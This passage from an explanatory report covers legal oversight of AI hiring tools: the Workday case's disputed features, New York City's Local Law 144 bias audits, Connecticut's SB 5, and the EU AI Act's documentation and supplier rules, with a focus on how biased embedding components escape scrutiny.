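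The case concerns Workday's features and has not reached the components inside them. Three features are in dispute: Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from a résumé and a job advertisement and rates the match from "low" to "strong"; Spotlight, which scores how well an application fits a job; and Fetch, which finds past applicants. Two companies built these features and trained them on different data. The law firm Seyfarth (2026) points out in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* that the court mostly refers to one "AI recommendation system" without defining it. The complaint also alleges that Workday's platform integrated pymetrics, while Workday's lawyers told the court that the connector only gives employers access to other companies' AI. No ruling so far requires Workday to disclose which embeddings, if any, its features use.

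### Audit laws in New York and the European Union

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021, bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates in the city about the tool. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity, but the law sets no minimum ratio and doesn't require the audit to cover age or disability.

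The pymetrics study also exposed a weakness in the law. City guidance lets an auditor use a vendor's historical data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues read the official example as merging all of it. An audit that merged the data this way could have passed pymetrics with a ratio of 0.90. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and in 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that only 18 of the 391 employers they checked had published an audit. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the maximum fine as $1,500 per violation per day, but the state comptroller's auditors criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025.

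Local Law 144 doesn't cover components directly. A biased embedding could lower a group's impact ratio and so show up in an audit, but the auditor doesn't have to identify the embedding, and nobody has to warn other companies that use it. Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026, also addresses discriminatory outcomes rather than their source. Mills reports that it bars employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, which gives them a reason to question vendors more closely. Federal policy may weaken that incentive, since a 2025 executive order put liability for discriminatory effects under review.

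The European Union's AI Act classifies software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The duties for such systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027. Vendors will then have to manage risks, examine their data for bias, monitor their systems after sale and keep technical documentation. That documentation must explain how they used or modified pretrained tools from other companies, which comes close to a component inventory. Regulators can demand to see it, but applicants and researchers have no general right to do so.

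Article 25 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, also requires a written agreement between the vendor of a high-risk system and any company that supplies a component for it. The supplier has to provide the information and technical access that the vendor needs to comply. A paid embedding service would fall under this rule. Free and open-source components are exempt unless they are general-purpose AI models, so the rule would probably not cover Stanford's public-domain GloVe vectors or Google's older file. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are also exempt until their design changes significantly. A vendor that built old word vectors into a hiring tool years ago may never have to document them if it doesn't significantly change the tool's design.
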